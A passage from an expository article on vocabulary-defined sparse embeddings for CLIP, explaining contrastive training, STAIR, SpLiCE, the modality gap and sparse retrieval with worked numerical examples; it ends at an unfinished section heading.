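# Vocabulary-defined sparse embeddings for CLIP and their limits on high-level semantics

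## CLIP embeddings, word vocabularies and what counts as high-level meaning

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings or vectors, so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar lists. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It is still widely used, and *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the default choice for the vision part of language models that accept images. A CLIP embedding typically has 512 or 768 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the image shows. Vocabulary-defined sparse embeddings are meant to fix this by describing each image with a small set of weighted words from a predefined list. An image may contain more than the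 words on the list can describe, and researchers disagree about how serious this problem is.

### How CLIP learns

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector. A second, the text encoder, turns each text into a vector of the same length, so that the two can be compared. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity. For vectors a and b,

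cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

CLIP's encoders are trained to match images with their texts, a task called contrastive learning. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted which words occur, regardless of order, learned to recognise object classes three times as fast. Replacing word prediction with matching brought a further fourfold gain.

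Suppose a batch holds just two pairs, a gull photograph and a dog photograph with their captions, and the encoders currently give these (invented) cosine similarities:

| | "a gull on a beach" | "a dog in a park" |
|---|---|---|
| gull photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| dog photograph | 0.15 | 0.25 |

CLIP multiplies every entry by a scaling factor, here 10, so the gull photograph's scores are 3 and 1. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, which gives the right caption a probability of 88%. The loss for that row is the negative logarithm of 0.88, or 0.13. The dog photograph's own caption gets 73%, for a loss of 0.31. The same calculation down the columns, which compares each caption with both images, gives a loss of 0.20 for each caption. The average of the four losses is 0.21. Encoders that gave every pairing the same similarity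 would have a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, which raises the similarities of the matching pairs, 0.30 and 0.25, and lowers the other two.

Each CLIP training batch held 32,768 image-caption pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings. The scaling factor, usually called the temperature, is learned; it started at about 14 and was capped at 100. The loss rewards any feature that helps distinguish a caption from the others in its batch, and among thousands of random captions, "gull" and "beach" are usually enough. Training therefore does less to teach the encoders which thing stands on which.

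### Classification and search

Once trained, the encoders can sort new images into categories they were not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", embeds all the sentences, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, matching a well-known earlier network without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

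They also found that single words make poor labels, and the sentence template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. ImageNet has classes for both construction cranes and the birds, and a text encoder given only "crane" has no context to distinguish them. Embeddings built from single words have the same ambiguity.

Retrieval works the same way, with images in place of categories. The system embeds a caption, ranks the images by their similarity to it, and returns the top ones. The usual score is Recall@1, or R@1, the share of queries for which the correct item ranks first. For *STAIR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained their own CLIP model at Apple. When it searched for images by caption, its R@1 was 36.2% on COCO-5K, a test set of everyday photographs, and 63.0% on the Flickr30K photographs. *Concepts Complement Dense Semantics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports higher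 scores of 59.0% and 83.4% for a dense baseline, but that baseline used a different image-text model tuned on each dataset, so the difference does not measure progress on one system. The paper also repeats an old complaint about these tests, that a search can return a good image and still count as wrong because the benchmark lists only one right answer.

### Why the numbers cannot be read

CLIP's vectors are tedious to read because they are dense, meaning that nearly every entry is non-zero. The bigger problem is that no entry has a meaning of its own. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof of why training does not give entries individual meanings.

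The loss depends on the vectors only through their similarities. Applying the same rotation R to every vector preserves lengths and angles, so (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b for every pair, and the loss stays the same even though the individual entries change. If some set of encoders is the best possible, every rotated version is equally good, so the loss does not favor a version in which, for example, entry 17 tracks beaches. *CCAR* (2026) restates this result and adds that contrastive training with human labels has the same symmetry.

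Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this in a contrastive model trained only on images. The images that scored highest on a given entry were unrelated, such as deer and aeroplanes. They then prohibited negative values, which most rotations would reintroduce. About 90% of each image's entries fell to zero, and the images that shared an entry resembled one another. This solves only part of the problem. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) finds that features common to many images still interfere with clean dimensions.

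The proof concerns single entries of an embedding and does not rule out meaningful directions in CLIP's space. Zero-shot classification depends on such directions, one of which is the vector for "a photo of a beach". We can therefore compare a dense embedding with one phrase at a time, but we can't read its meaning directly from its entries.

### Fixed and learned dimensions

A sparse vector is mostly zeros. Its sparsity, written L0, is the number of nonzero entries. If an image's vector has only ten nonzero entries, and each stands for something, a person can go through them all. The methods differ mainly in how the entries get their meanings.

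In a vocabulary-defined embedding, the labels are chosen before the embedding is computed. Chen and colleagues use the 30,522 words and word fragments in the vocabulary of BERT, an older language model, and train their encoders to output a weight for each. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) use 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. They leave CLIP unchanged and rewrite its image vectors as mixtures of the text vectors for those words and phrases, after correcting for the "modality gap", CLIP's tendency to place image and text vectors in separate regions.

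Learned dimensions are labelled only after training, if at all. Qin and colleagues at Meta and Oxford fix only the number of dimensions, 55,296, and training determines what each responds to. Fewer than 1% are active for a typical input. To name a dimension, they run 98,619 English words through the text encoder and see which activate it most. The word list only supplies labels, so the model can still use a dimension that no word fits.

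A photograph from Chen and colleagues, captioned "A seagull standing on the sand of a beach," shows the difference.

CLIP represents the photograph as a dense vector of 512 numbers, such as 0.03, −0.01 and 0.05. These values are made up, but real ones would be no more informative.

The STAIR model's list of weighted words begins with the fragments ##gul (2.09) and ##ll (1.56), followed by "photograph" (1.35), "plumage" and "waves" (about 1.2 each), and "beach" and "bird" (about 1.1 each). The ## marks a fragment that continues a word, so the top two entries are evidently parts of "seagull". Most of these entries are easy to understand, but some of the others are odd. "Reintroduced" and "schleswig" are both in the top twenty, and "stillness" and "turbulent" tie at 0.79. Neither "sand" nor "standing" is in the top twenty.

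Learned features would represent the photograph as a list of a few hundred active dimensions out of 55,296, such as feature 8,112 at one strength and feature 30,950 at another (the feature numbers are again invented). This list is hardly more readable than the dense vector until somebody inspects the words and images that activate each feature. Feature 8,112 may turn out to mean "seabird", or something that takes a sentence to describe.

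### Four ways to be beyond the vocabulary

Critics of word lists say that some meaning lies outside the vocabulary. This objection covers at least four complaints, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the vocabulary merely lacks a name for something. Bhalla and colleagues found that many ImageNet categories are animals that one or two words cannot easily describe, such as the red-breasted merganser and the American Staffordshire terrier. When they added the category names to the vocabulary, accuracy rose significantly. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with "German Shepherd Dog", which their vocabulary breaks into separate words, two of which usually have nothing to do with dogs. They suggest a better-tuned vocabulary, which seems right. This therefore seems the least worrying of the four problems, since adding the missing names would fix it.

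A longer word list helps much less with relations. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words, so a vector that records only how strongly each word applies cannot distinguish them. Kim and colleagues included 1,082 relations in the vocabulary they built for Flickr30K, but to keep the vector small, they gave dimensions to single things and single relations, not to whole combinations. Their embedding can therefore record "leaning" without recording who leans on what. CLIP's dense vector may not do any better. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of this kind behaved like unordered bags of words, so the information about who chased whom may already be missing before the word list is applied.

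Themes and moods usually have ordinary English names, such as "freedom" and "violence", and STAIR's vocabulary included "stillness" for the gull photograph. But the weight on "stillness" may not follow how still the picture is. Researchers call a dimension grounded if it responds to the ordinary meaning of the word that labels it. The tie between "stillness" and "turbulent" is weak evidence against grounding, because it comes from one photograph and the waves behind a motionless bird may well be turbulent. Viewers also disagree about themes and moods. In *Seeing the Intangible*, a survey of how computer vision handles abstract categories, Martinez Pandiani and Presutti (2023) stress that one picture can mean different things to different people, and to the same person on different occasions.

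The remaining case is visual regularities for which no language has a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that machines form concepts people lack. Their best evidence is work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that the concepts were real, new and learnable. This does not show that CLIP has wordless concepts, but it would be rash to rule them out.

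Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be able to describe any concept if enough of them are combined, but argue that the description would often be too cumbersome to use, as if one had to explain what a house is each time instead of saying "house". This matters especially for sparse embeddings, where every extra word is another non-zero entry. A concept that takes forty words to describe would not fit in a vector meant to have ten or twenty non-zero entries.

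Researchers do not choose among these four and usually write "high-level semantics". Qin and colleagues write that a predefined space "limits the model's ability to capture high-level semantics beyond the vocabulary". Chen and colleagues had already conceded this limit in their own method, and neither paper defines the term. Bhalla and colleagues use "high-level concept" for a dalmatian, which their method describes with words for dogs and for black and white spots. In the scheme that Martinez Pandiani and Presutti draw from earlier work, however, a dalmatian belongs to the middle level, with other objects, people and places. Colours, edges and textures make up the low level. The top level "lacks an explicit and consistent definition", but they sort its contents into commonsense matters (actions, events and relations between objects), emotions, aesthetic qualities such as atmosphere, and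 interpretations such as symbols and abstract ideas. Relations and themes fit in the top level, but an unlisted species of duck does not, and a regularity without a name has no obvious place anywhere in the scheme. A result about duck species therefore does not show how well a method captures moods, even if researchers call both "high-level".

The research divides into three positions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a few ordinary words and short phrases can carry the meaning in a CLIP embedding, and that most of what they leave out is not meaning. Qin and colleagues argue that a word list fixed in advance is too narrow, so training should find the dimensions and people should name them afterwards. Kim and colleagues argue that named dimensions and a dense embedding should be used together, since each supplies what the other misses.

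## STAIR: training image and text encoders to output weighted word pieces

STAIR (Sparse Text And Image Representation) was the earliest strong case that words are enough to represent images and text. In 2023, Chen and colleagues took CLIP's design and made both encoders output word weights. The resulting model performed about as well as a dense CLIP, and better on several tests. Earlier readable image vectors had mostly performed worse than dense ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that previous researchers had trained on too little data, and that their fixed vocabularies of perhaps several thousand concepts could not represent anything missing from the list.

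STAIR was trained on 1.1 billion image-text pairs, most of them from Apple's internal collections. It uses BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of words. Because the pieces can be combined, the vocabulary covers far more words than it has entries. For a photograph of a Japanese airliner, STAIR's top twenty pieces include "boeing", "77" and "##7", which presumably spell out 777. However, the vector holds only weights, so it does not record that "77" and "##7" belong together. Some entries are also unreadable by themselves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval-based Disentangled Representation Learning with Natural Language Supervision*, used nearly the same vocabulary, and a spelling checker recognised just over 20,000 of their 29,522 entries.

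### From image patches to word weights

STAIR keeps CLIP's two encoders and replaces only the last step. The image encoder cuts a picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each patch, and the text encoder computes one for each word piece of the caption. CLIP then condenses each input's vectors into a single dense vector, whereas STAIR sends them through a "token projection head".

1. At every position j (a patch or a piece of the caption), the head gives each of the 30,522 word pieces a score, p(h_j) = e · transform(h_j) + b. Here h_j is the vector at that position, "transform" is a small neural layer, e holds one vector for each word piece, and b holds one constant for each.
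2. For each word piece, the head keeps only the highest score over all positions.
3. It replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU, then adds 1 and takes the natural logarithm.

The whole calculation for one word piece is

weight = log(1 + ReLU(max_j p(h_j))).

Suppose a picture has three patches, whose scores for "cake" are 0.2, 5.0 and 1.0. The highest is 5.0, so the weight is log(1 + 5.0) = 1.79. If all three scores were negative, ReLU would give 0, the weight would be log(1 + 0) = 0, and "cake" would drop out of the vector. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a couple cutting a wedding cake has a weight of 1.75 for "cake", which corresponds to a highest patch score of about 4.75.

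The logarithm stops a single word from dominating. A score of 50 would give a weight of 3.93, just over twice the weight for a score of 5. Because STAIR takes the maximum across patches, one patch is enough to put a word into the vector, so a small object can count as much as a large one. But the vector does not show which patch that was, or how many others also scored highly.

The text encoder also uses the vectors in e to embed its input. Chen and colleagues believe this sharing helps tie each output dimension to its word. It cannot be enough by itself, since they still needed a special training procedure to keep the words meaningful.

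### The penalty for overused words

STAIR learns to match images with captions through the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. That loss alone does not keep most of the weights at zero, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty from earlier work on text search, the FLOPS loss:

L_FLOPS = Σ_k ( (1/N) Σ_i w_k(i) )²,

where w_k(i) is the weight of word piece k in the i-th of the N images in a batch. For each word piece, one takes the average weight over the batch and squares it, then adds up the squares. The captions have a penalty of their own.

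Squaring each word piece's average weight encourages the encoders to spread weight over many word pieces. If one word piece has a weight of 1 in all four images of a batch, its average is 1 and the penalty is 1. If each image instead has its own word piece with a weight of 1, the four averages are 0.25 each and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.25, although the total weight is the same. Without squaring, the penalty would be 1 in both cases. The penalty is named after floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computer, because comparing two sparse vectors requires arithmetic only where both have a non-zero entry.

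The same squaring also penalizes rare words less than common ones. In the batch of four, giving one image a weight of 0.4 for a word piece that no other image uses adds 0.01 to the penalty, while adding 0.4 to a piece that already has a weight of 1 in every image adds 0.21. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Unified Lexical Representation for Interpretable Visual-Language Alignment* that the FLOPS loss sometimes pushes an encoder to activate rare words unrelated to the image. This may be why "schleswig" and "reintroduced" were activated for a gull on a beach, although Chen and colleagues do not say so.

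Li and colleagues replaced it with an "overuse penalty", which multiplies each squared average by that word's share of all the activation in the batch. Ignoring a constant factor, the shared word in the example still has a penalty of 1, while the four separate words now have a combined penalty of 0.06. A meaningless word that appears in many images is therefore penalized much more heavily. But the formula does not raise the penalty for an irrelevant rare word that appears only once, so it seems to solve only part of the problem.

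Chen and colleagues tried three strengths of STAIR's sparsity penalty. At all three, captions had far fewer active word pieces than the 512 numbers in a dense CLIP vector, but images had a number comparable to 512. The twenty words printed beside each sample image are therefore the highest-weighted entries in a list that can contain hundreds. A stronger penalty shortened the list and lowered accuracy, more in retrieval than in classification.

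### Three training stages

The contrastive loss depends on whether the right image and caption match, and the encoders can use any word piece to match them. If both encoders gave "clue" a high weight for every skiing scene, the pairs would still match. This happened when Chen and colleagues trained STAIR in a single stage, so they split the training into three stages.

In stage 1, a mask sets every weight in the caption's vector to zero except those of the word pieces in the caption. For "Two ducks floating together on water", the text encoder can adjust the weights of "ducks" and "water" but cannot add "pond". The image encoder can match such a vector only by activating the words people used for the picture, which ties each dimension to the ordinary meaning of its word piece.

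Stage 2 removes the mask and freezes the image encoder, so the text encoder has to match image vectors that are already in readable words. It can add related words, such as "pond" for the ducks, but giving words arbitrary meanings would not improve the match, because the image encoder can no longer adapt to them.

Stage 3 trains both encoders together to improve the matching. Nothing in the loss keeps the word pieces tied to their meanings, so Chen and colleagues rely on the good start from the earlier stages and on a maximum learning rate ten times lower, which they chose to keep the model from losing what it had learned. Stage 1 alone gave reasonable accuracy, stage 2 helped mainly with ImageNet, and stage 3 raised every score.

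STAIR does more than look up the words a user types, and its accuracy depends heavily on the freedom that the text encoder gains after stage 1. Chen and colleagues also ran the finished model without its text encoder, giving every word piece in a query the same weight and adding no others. ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.6% to 50.0%, and R@1 for finding COCO images by caption fell from 41.1% to 21.0%. Part of the loss comes from giving words like "a" and "of" as much weight as "duck".

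### Results against CLIP

Chen and colleagues compared STAIR with a CLIP model that they trained on the same 1.1 billion pairs, with the same kind of encoders and the same batch size of 16,384. In an appendix, they also report scores for a CLIP model trained with double that batch size. The retrieval rows show R@1 and the others show accuracy. All scores are percentages, measured without any training on the benchmarks.

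| Test | CLIP | STAIR | CLIP, double batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, caption to image | 36.2 | 41.1 | 39.0 |
| COCO, image to caption | 53.4 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| Flickr30K, caption to image | 63.0 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 79.6 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet | 65.1 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.0 | 53.0 | not given |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 52.4 | 51.0 | not given |

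The largest gain is on SVHN, where the model has to read a digit in a photograph. Chen and colleagues credit the vocabulary, since the task calls for an exact match. STAIR did slightly worse than CLIP on EuroSAT and on another set of aerial images. But when Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the finished vectors, STAIR beat CLIP on all nine classification datasets, including both aerial ones. So STAIR's vectors apparently contain information about land use that the names of the land types don't pick out very well. The classifier also had 30,522 numbers to work with, compared with 512 for CLIP's, which Chen and colleagues think helped.

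The comparison is uneven because STAIR trained for 1.2 million steps over its three stages, while CLIP trained for 600,000. The CLIP model trained with twice the batch size is arguably a fairer comparison, since it would have processed as many pairs as STAIR if it also ran for 600,000 steps. Against that model, STAIR's lead in finding COCO images shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.1, its lead in finding COCO captions nearly disappears, and it falls behind on Flickr30K and ImageNet.

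The single-stage STAIR, trained on the same schedule as the ordinary CLIP, reached 40.5% on COCO caption-to-image search, against CLIP's 36.2%, but only 64.0% on ImageNet. The gain on COCO therefore seems to come from the large sparse output rather than extra training. The full STAIR's small gain on ImageNet may well come from its longer training.

Outsiders could not check this directly, because most of the data was private and Apple had released neither code nor model when other researchers wanted to compare. The closest available check comes from Zhou and colleagues, who worked on the same idea at about the same time. They trained their model, VDR, on 15 million public pairs and compared it with a CLIP that had a similar text encoder and the same training. VDR scored 38.7% on ImageNet, compared with 32.4% for CLIP, and 17.4% on COCO caption-to-image search, compared with 13.6%. They kept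 only the 512 largest weights in each VDR vector, so it had no more non-zero numbers than a CLIP vector.

I take these results to show that a word-based output need not cost accuracy on ordinary retrieval and classification.

 

The tests are a weaker measure of how well STAIR captures themes or moods, because COCO and Flickr30K captions mostly describe plain scenes, such as a seagull on a beach. STAIR can therefore score well on them even though, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not capture high-level semantics.

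### Searching with an inverted index

Word weights also allow a system to search images the way a text search engine searches documents, with an inverted index. For every word piece, the index holds a list of the images in which that piece has a non-zero weight. With four images and invented weights, part of it might look like this:

| Word piece | Images and weights |
|---|---|
| beach | A 1.1, B 0.9 |
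| dog | B 1.5, C 1.2 |
| cake | D 1.8 |

Suppose the text encoder turns the query "a dog on a beach" into "dog" at 1.4 and "beach" at 1.0. The system opens the lists for those two words, multiplies each image's weight for a word by the query's weight for it, and adds up the products for each image. Image B gets 1.5 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 3.0, image C gets 1.68 and image A gets 1.1. The system skips image D because it is in neither list. In a collection of millions, skipping most of the images could save a lot of time.

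Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LexLIP*, built such an index at Microsoft for a word-based model of their own. They multiplied each weight by 100 and rounded down, so that ordinary text search software could treat a weight of 1.56 as a word that occurs 156 times. They then searched about a million images on a CPU:

| System | Queries per second | Index size | R@1, caption to image |
|---|---|---|---|
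| CLIP | 3.6 | 2.0 GB | 14.0 |
| LexLIP, all weights | 19.7 | 152 MB | 48.6 |
| LexLIP, top 32 weights | 249 | 71 MB | 42.0 |
| LexLIP, top 12 weights | 797 | 41 MB | 22.3 |

STAIR's headline result is a search 221 times as fast as CLIP's, but that version keeps only twelve weights per image and finds the right image less than half as often as the full version. Keeping 32 weights seems like the better tradeoff.

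The speed advantage also depends on how the dense system searches. Large systems often use approximate indexes that examine only a small part of the collection, whereas Luo and colleagues describe dense search as comparing the query with every image. Nguyen, Hendriksen and colleagues tested an approximate index on 123,000 COCO images in *Multimodal Learned Sparse Retrieval with Probabilistic Expansion Control* (2024). The dense model handled 13,277 queries per second, while their word-based model with an inverted index handled 6. The inverted index's lists were too long, since an average caption shared 11.5 active word pieces with an average image. When they stopped the model from adding words that were not in the caption, it reached 449 queries per second, still about thirty times slower than the dense search.

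However, an inverted index is easier to keep up to date. Chen and colleagues point out that large dense indexes usually group and compress vectors according to the data they hold, so they may require new computation when the collection changes. Adding an image to an inverted index only means adding its entries to the lists. This benefit comes from sparsity rather than from the use of words. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) describes the same advantage for an index over learned visual features that have no predefined names.

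### Later word-based models

Some researchers have followed STAIR in learning word weights during the main training, while others have converted a finished dense model, and the two approaches score differently. Each row below compares a word-based model with its closest dense counterpart on COCO caption-to-image search (R@1). The rows should not be compared with one another, because the models from Luo et al., Nguyen et al. and Song et al. had further training on COCO.

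| Work | Dense counterpart | Dense | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CLIP, same data | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | CLIP with a BERT text encoder, same data | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | Same framework with dense output | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The frozen model they converted | 57.3 | 54.5 |
| Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse and Dense Retrievers Learn Better Together* | Dense output of the same jointly trained model | 58.7 | 57.6 |

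Luo and colleagues keep the words meaningful with a reconstruction task. Their model, LexLIP, uses its word weights to average ordinary word vectors, and a deliberately weak decoder must fill in a caption's hidden words from that average. The decoder can succeed only if the important words have high weights. After training on 14.3 million pairs and then on COCO, LexLIP reached 53.2% for finding images and 70.2% for finding captions.

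Nguyen and colleagues left BLIP, a strong dense model, unchanged and trained only a small layer that turns its vectors into word weights, which took about two hours on one graphics processor. At first the layer can use only the words in the caption, and the probability that it can add others rises gradually to one. This does in a single run roughly what STAIR does in stages. Without this control, the top words for a man on a moped included "accent", "yourself" and "natural". The version without it scored slightly better, 55.9% against 54.7%, so making the words readable lowered the score by 1.2 points here. An average caption and image shared 343 active word pieces without the control and 79 with it.

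A layer on top of a frozen model can use only what the dense vector already contains. Song, Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the last layer of BLIP's encoders, using a weighted sum of the dense and word-based similarity scores to train both outputs. The word-based output scored 57.6% on COCO, compared with 57.0% for the original BLIP, and 82.0% on Flickr30K, compared with 83.2%. The same model's dense output beat the word-based one on both datasets. Converting a good dense model's output into words seems to lose a little accuracy, even with this additional training.

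Li and colleagues combined two existing models that had never been trained together, DINOv2 for images and the language model Llama 2 for text. They argue that captions mention only part of what a picture shows, so they prompted Llama 2 to predict a caption's important words instead of encoding the caption itself. They also cut Llama 2's vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 17,149 by removing unused and meaningless ones. Trained on 9.2 million image-text pairs, their model beat models trained from scratch on as many as 1.1 billion, the size of STAIR's training set. DINOv2 and Llama 2 had already been trained extensively, however, so the actual gap in training data is smaller.

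The strongest recent model of this type, *UEmbed* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a much larger vocabulary. It is built from language models that accept images and video, and its vocabulary has 184,016 entries after merging those that differ only in capitals, accents or spacing. A single vector would have trouble predicting weights for so many words, so UEmbed adds 16 special tokens to the end of the input and uses each to score a cluster of related words. It also produces a dense vector.

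On MMEB-v2, a collection of 78 test datasets with images, videos and documents, the largest UEmbed model scored 71.0 with word weights and 71.8 with its dense vector. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a dense model trained on large-scale proprietary data, scored 77.8. UEmbed's words can be quite specific, such as "Singapore" for one skyline. But the bigger vocabulary also includes odd entries such as "_alt", and in classification the model tends to activate loosely related words.

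Word weights trailed dense vectors by only 0.1 points on documents and 0.7 on images, but by 1.5 on video. The UEmbed researchers suspect that a flat list of word weights has too little room for everything that happens over time, which would fit the worry about relations and events. But the evidence is thin, because in the middle-sized UEmbed model the word weights did slightly better than the dense vector at classifying videos.

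## SpLiCE: rewriting a finished CLIP embedding as a few words

Unlike STAIR, SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., NeurIPS 2024) needs no training and works on existing CLIP models. It takes CLIP's vector for an image and looks for a few words whose weighted text vectors add up to nearly the same vector. The usual settings give 15 to 30 words per image, far fewer than STAIR activates.

The weighted words describe the image. Their sum is a dense vector that approximates the original embedding and can replace it in classification or search, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

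### The word list

SpLiCE's 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases are the most frequent ones in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Bhalla and colleagues first filtered out sexually explicit and other unsuitable samples, and also removed near-duplicates from the list of words and phrases.

Earlier methods for explaining a model with named concepts often needed an expert to choose the concepts for each task, and a long list made the explanations hard to follow. SpLiCE can use a long, general list because nearly all the weights are zero, so a reader sees only a few of the 15,000 entries. Bhalla and colleagues kept the number of words below 32, a limit they took from earlier research on how many concepts people can take in.

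CLIP's text encoder turns each vocabulary entry into a vector, and these vectors form the dictionary. An ambiguous word such as "crane" gets only one vector. Because the vocabulary is based on word frequency in web captions, it contains clutter such as "last post" alongside "dog" and "beach".

### The modality gap and centring

CLIP's image vectors and word vectors lie in different parts of its space, so an image vector cannot be built out of word vectors as they stand. Bhalla and colleagues compared random pairs of COCO images and captions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. Images and texts therefore occupy separate narrow cones.

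Contrastive training seems to cause this gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) trained CLIP from scratch and measured the gap before and after. Before training, the average image vector and the average text vector coincided, and a simple classifier could not tell images from text. After training, it separated them perfectly. Embedding size makes little difference. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports a distance of 0.34 to 0.35 between the two averages for embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) suggests that the separation is useful. CLIP places ambiguous inputs near the average and distinctive ones farther out. A distinctive photograph may have a vague caption, so a shared location could not suit both.

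An invented example shows why the gap prevents a reconstruction but does not stop CLIP from working. Each vector has four numbers, of which two encode the content and two encode whether the input is a photograph or a text.

| | Dog | Beach | Photograph | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach photograph | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word "beach" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

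The dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "dog" and 0 with "beach", so CLIP labels it correctly. But both words have a zero in the photograph column, so no mix of them with positive weights has a cosine similarity with the photograph above 0.5.

SpLiCE removes the difference by subtracting the average image vector from every image and the average word vector from every word. In this example, the image average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the word average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1). The dog photograph and the word "dog" both become (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), so the word matches the image exactly. Centring also makes "dog" and "beach" opposites, but only because the example has two words. SpLiCE then rescales each vector to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues compute the image average from COCO's training images and the word average from their own vocabulary.

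Subtracting an average could also remove meaning. To check, Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on the average image vector and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly describe photographs in general, so the loss is probably small for everyday pictures. An average taken from COCO may suit X-rays or satellite images less well.

More recent work supports the idea that the gap is mostly a fixed offset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that directions belonging to only one modality account for the whole gap, and that removing them closes it without harming performance. But closing the gap does not guarantee a better match between images and texts. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which closing the gap did not improve results.

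Images and texts may also differ in ways that shifting their averages cannot correct. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes a learned matrix that transforms the text vectors before comparing them with images. This recovers information that ordinary CLIP matching misses about which properties belong to which object. SpLiCE has no such step, so it can correct the average position of the word vectors but not their arrangement around that average.

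### Finding the weights

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the shortest list of words whose weighted sum has at least some chosen cosine similarity with the image. That search is hopeless in practice, since there are about 10⁶⁵ ways to pick 20 entries out of 15,000. Bhalla and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem, known in statistics as the Lasso:

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ_i w_i, with every w_i ≥ 0.

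Here z is the centred image vector, C is the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors, and w holds one weight per word. The left-hand term measures how far the weighted sum of word vectors is from the image vector. The right-hand term penalises the total weight, with the strength of the penalty set by λ. A higher λ gives a shorter list of words and a worse match to the image.

Suppose the vocabulary has two entries, "dog" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0, 1), and the image vector is z = (0.8, 0.6). The expression to minimise is

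(w_dog − 0.8)² + (w_beach − 0.6)² + 2λ(w_dog + w_beach).

Setting the derivative for "dog" to zero gives 2(w_dog − 0.8) + 2λ = 0, so w_dog = 0.8 − λ. Similarly, w_beach = 0.6 − λ. If either result is negative, that weight is zero.

| λ | "dog" | "beach" | Cosine similarity with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.997 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

At λ = 0.25, the description keeps both words, and the reconstruction points in almost exactly the same direction as the original embedding. At λ = 0.65, the penalty exceeds the contribution of "beach", so only "dog" remains and the reconstruction's similarity to the original falls to 0.8. At λ = 0.8 and above, no words remain.

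The penalty also makes the weights too small. At λ = 0.25, the sum has a length of 0.65, so SpLiCE rescales it to length 1, adds the image average back and rescales again to get a vector that can replace the original. Rescaling does not restore the proportions between weights, so "dog", which started out a third stronger than "beach", ends up 57% stronger. Bhalla and colleagues read a weight as the prominence of a concept in the image, which is reasonable for ranking concepts but not for measuring how much more prominent one is than another.

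Real word vectors also overlap, so including one entry can reduce the weights of others. If the example vocabulary also contains the phrase "beach dog", with the vector (0.8, 0.6), the best solution at λ = 0.25 gives the phrase a weight of 0.75 and the two single words zero, because the phrase can replace both words with a lower penalty. A photograph of a dog can therefore have a weight of zero for "dog".

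Something like this may explain why most of the words SpLiCE selects are nouns. Bhalla and colleagues found that adjectives and verbs appear much less often and with smaller weights. They suggest that a noun often already contains the information, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit". A missing adjective therefore does not show that the CLIP embedding lacks information about that property.

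Later papers have adapted this kind of decomposition. *SCoCCA* (2026) keeps the Lasso step but learns its dictionary from paired image and text vectors. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses sparse, non-negative combinations of concept vectors to describe directions in CLIP's own weights, without using any images. Its method adds a term that favours words related to those already chosen, because words that reconstruct a vector well may still be unrelated to one another.

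### Why the weights cannot be negative

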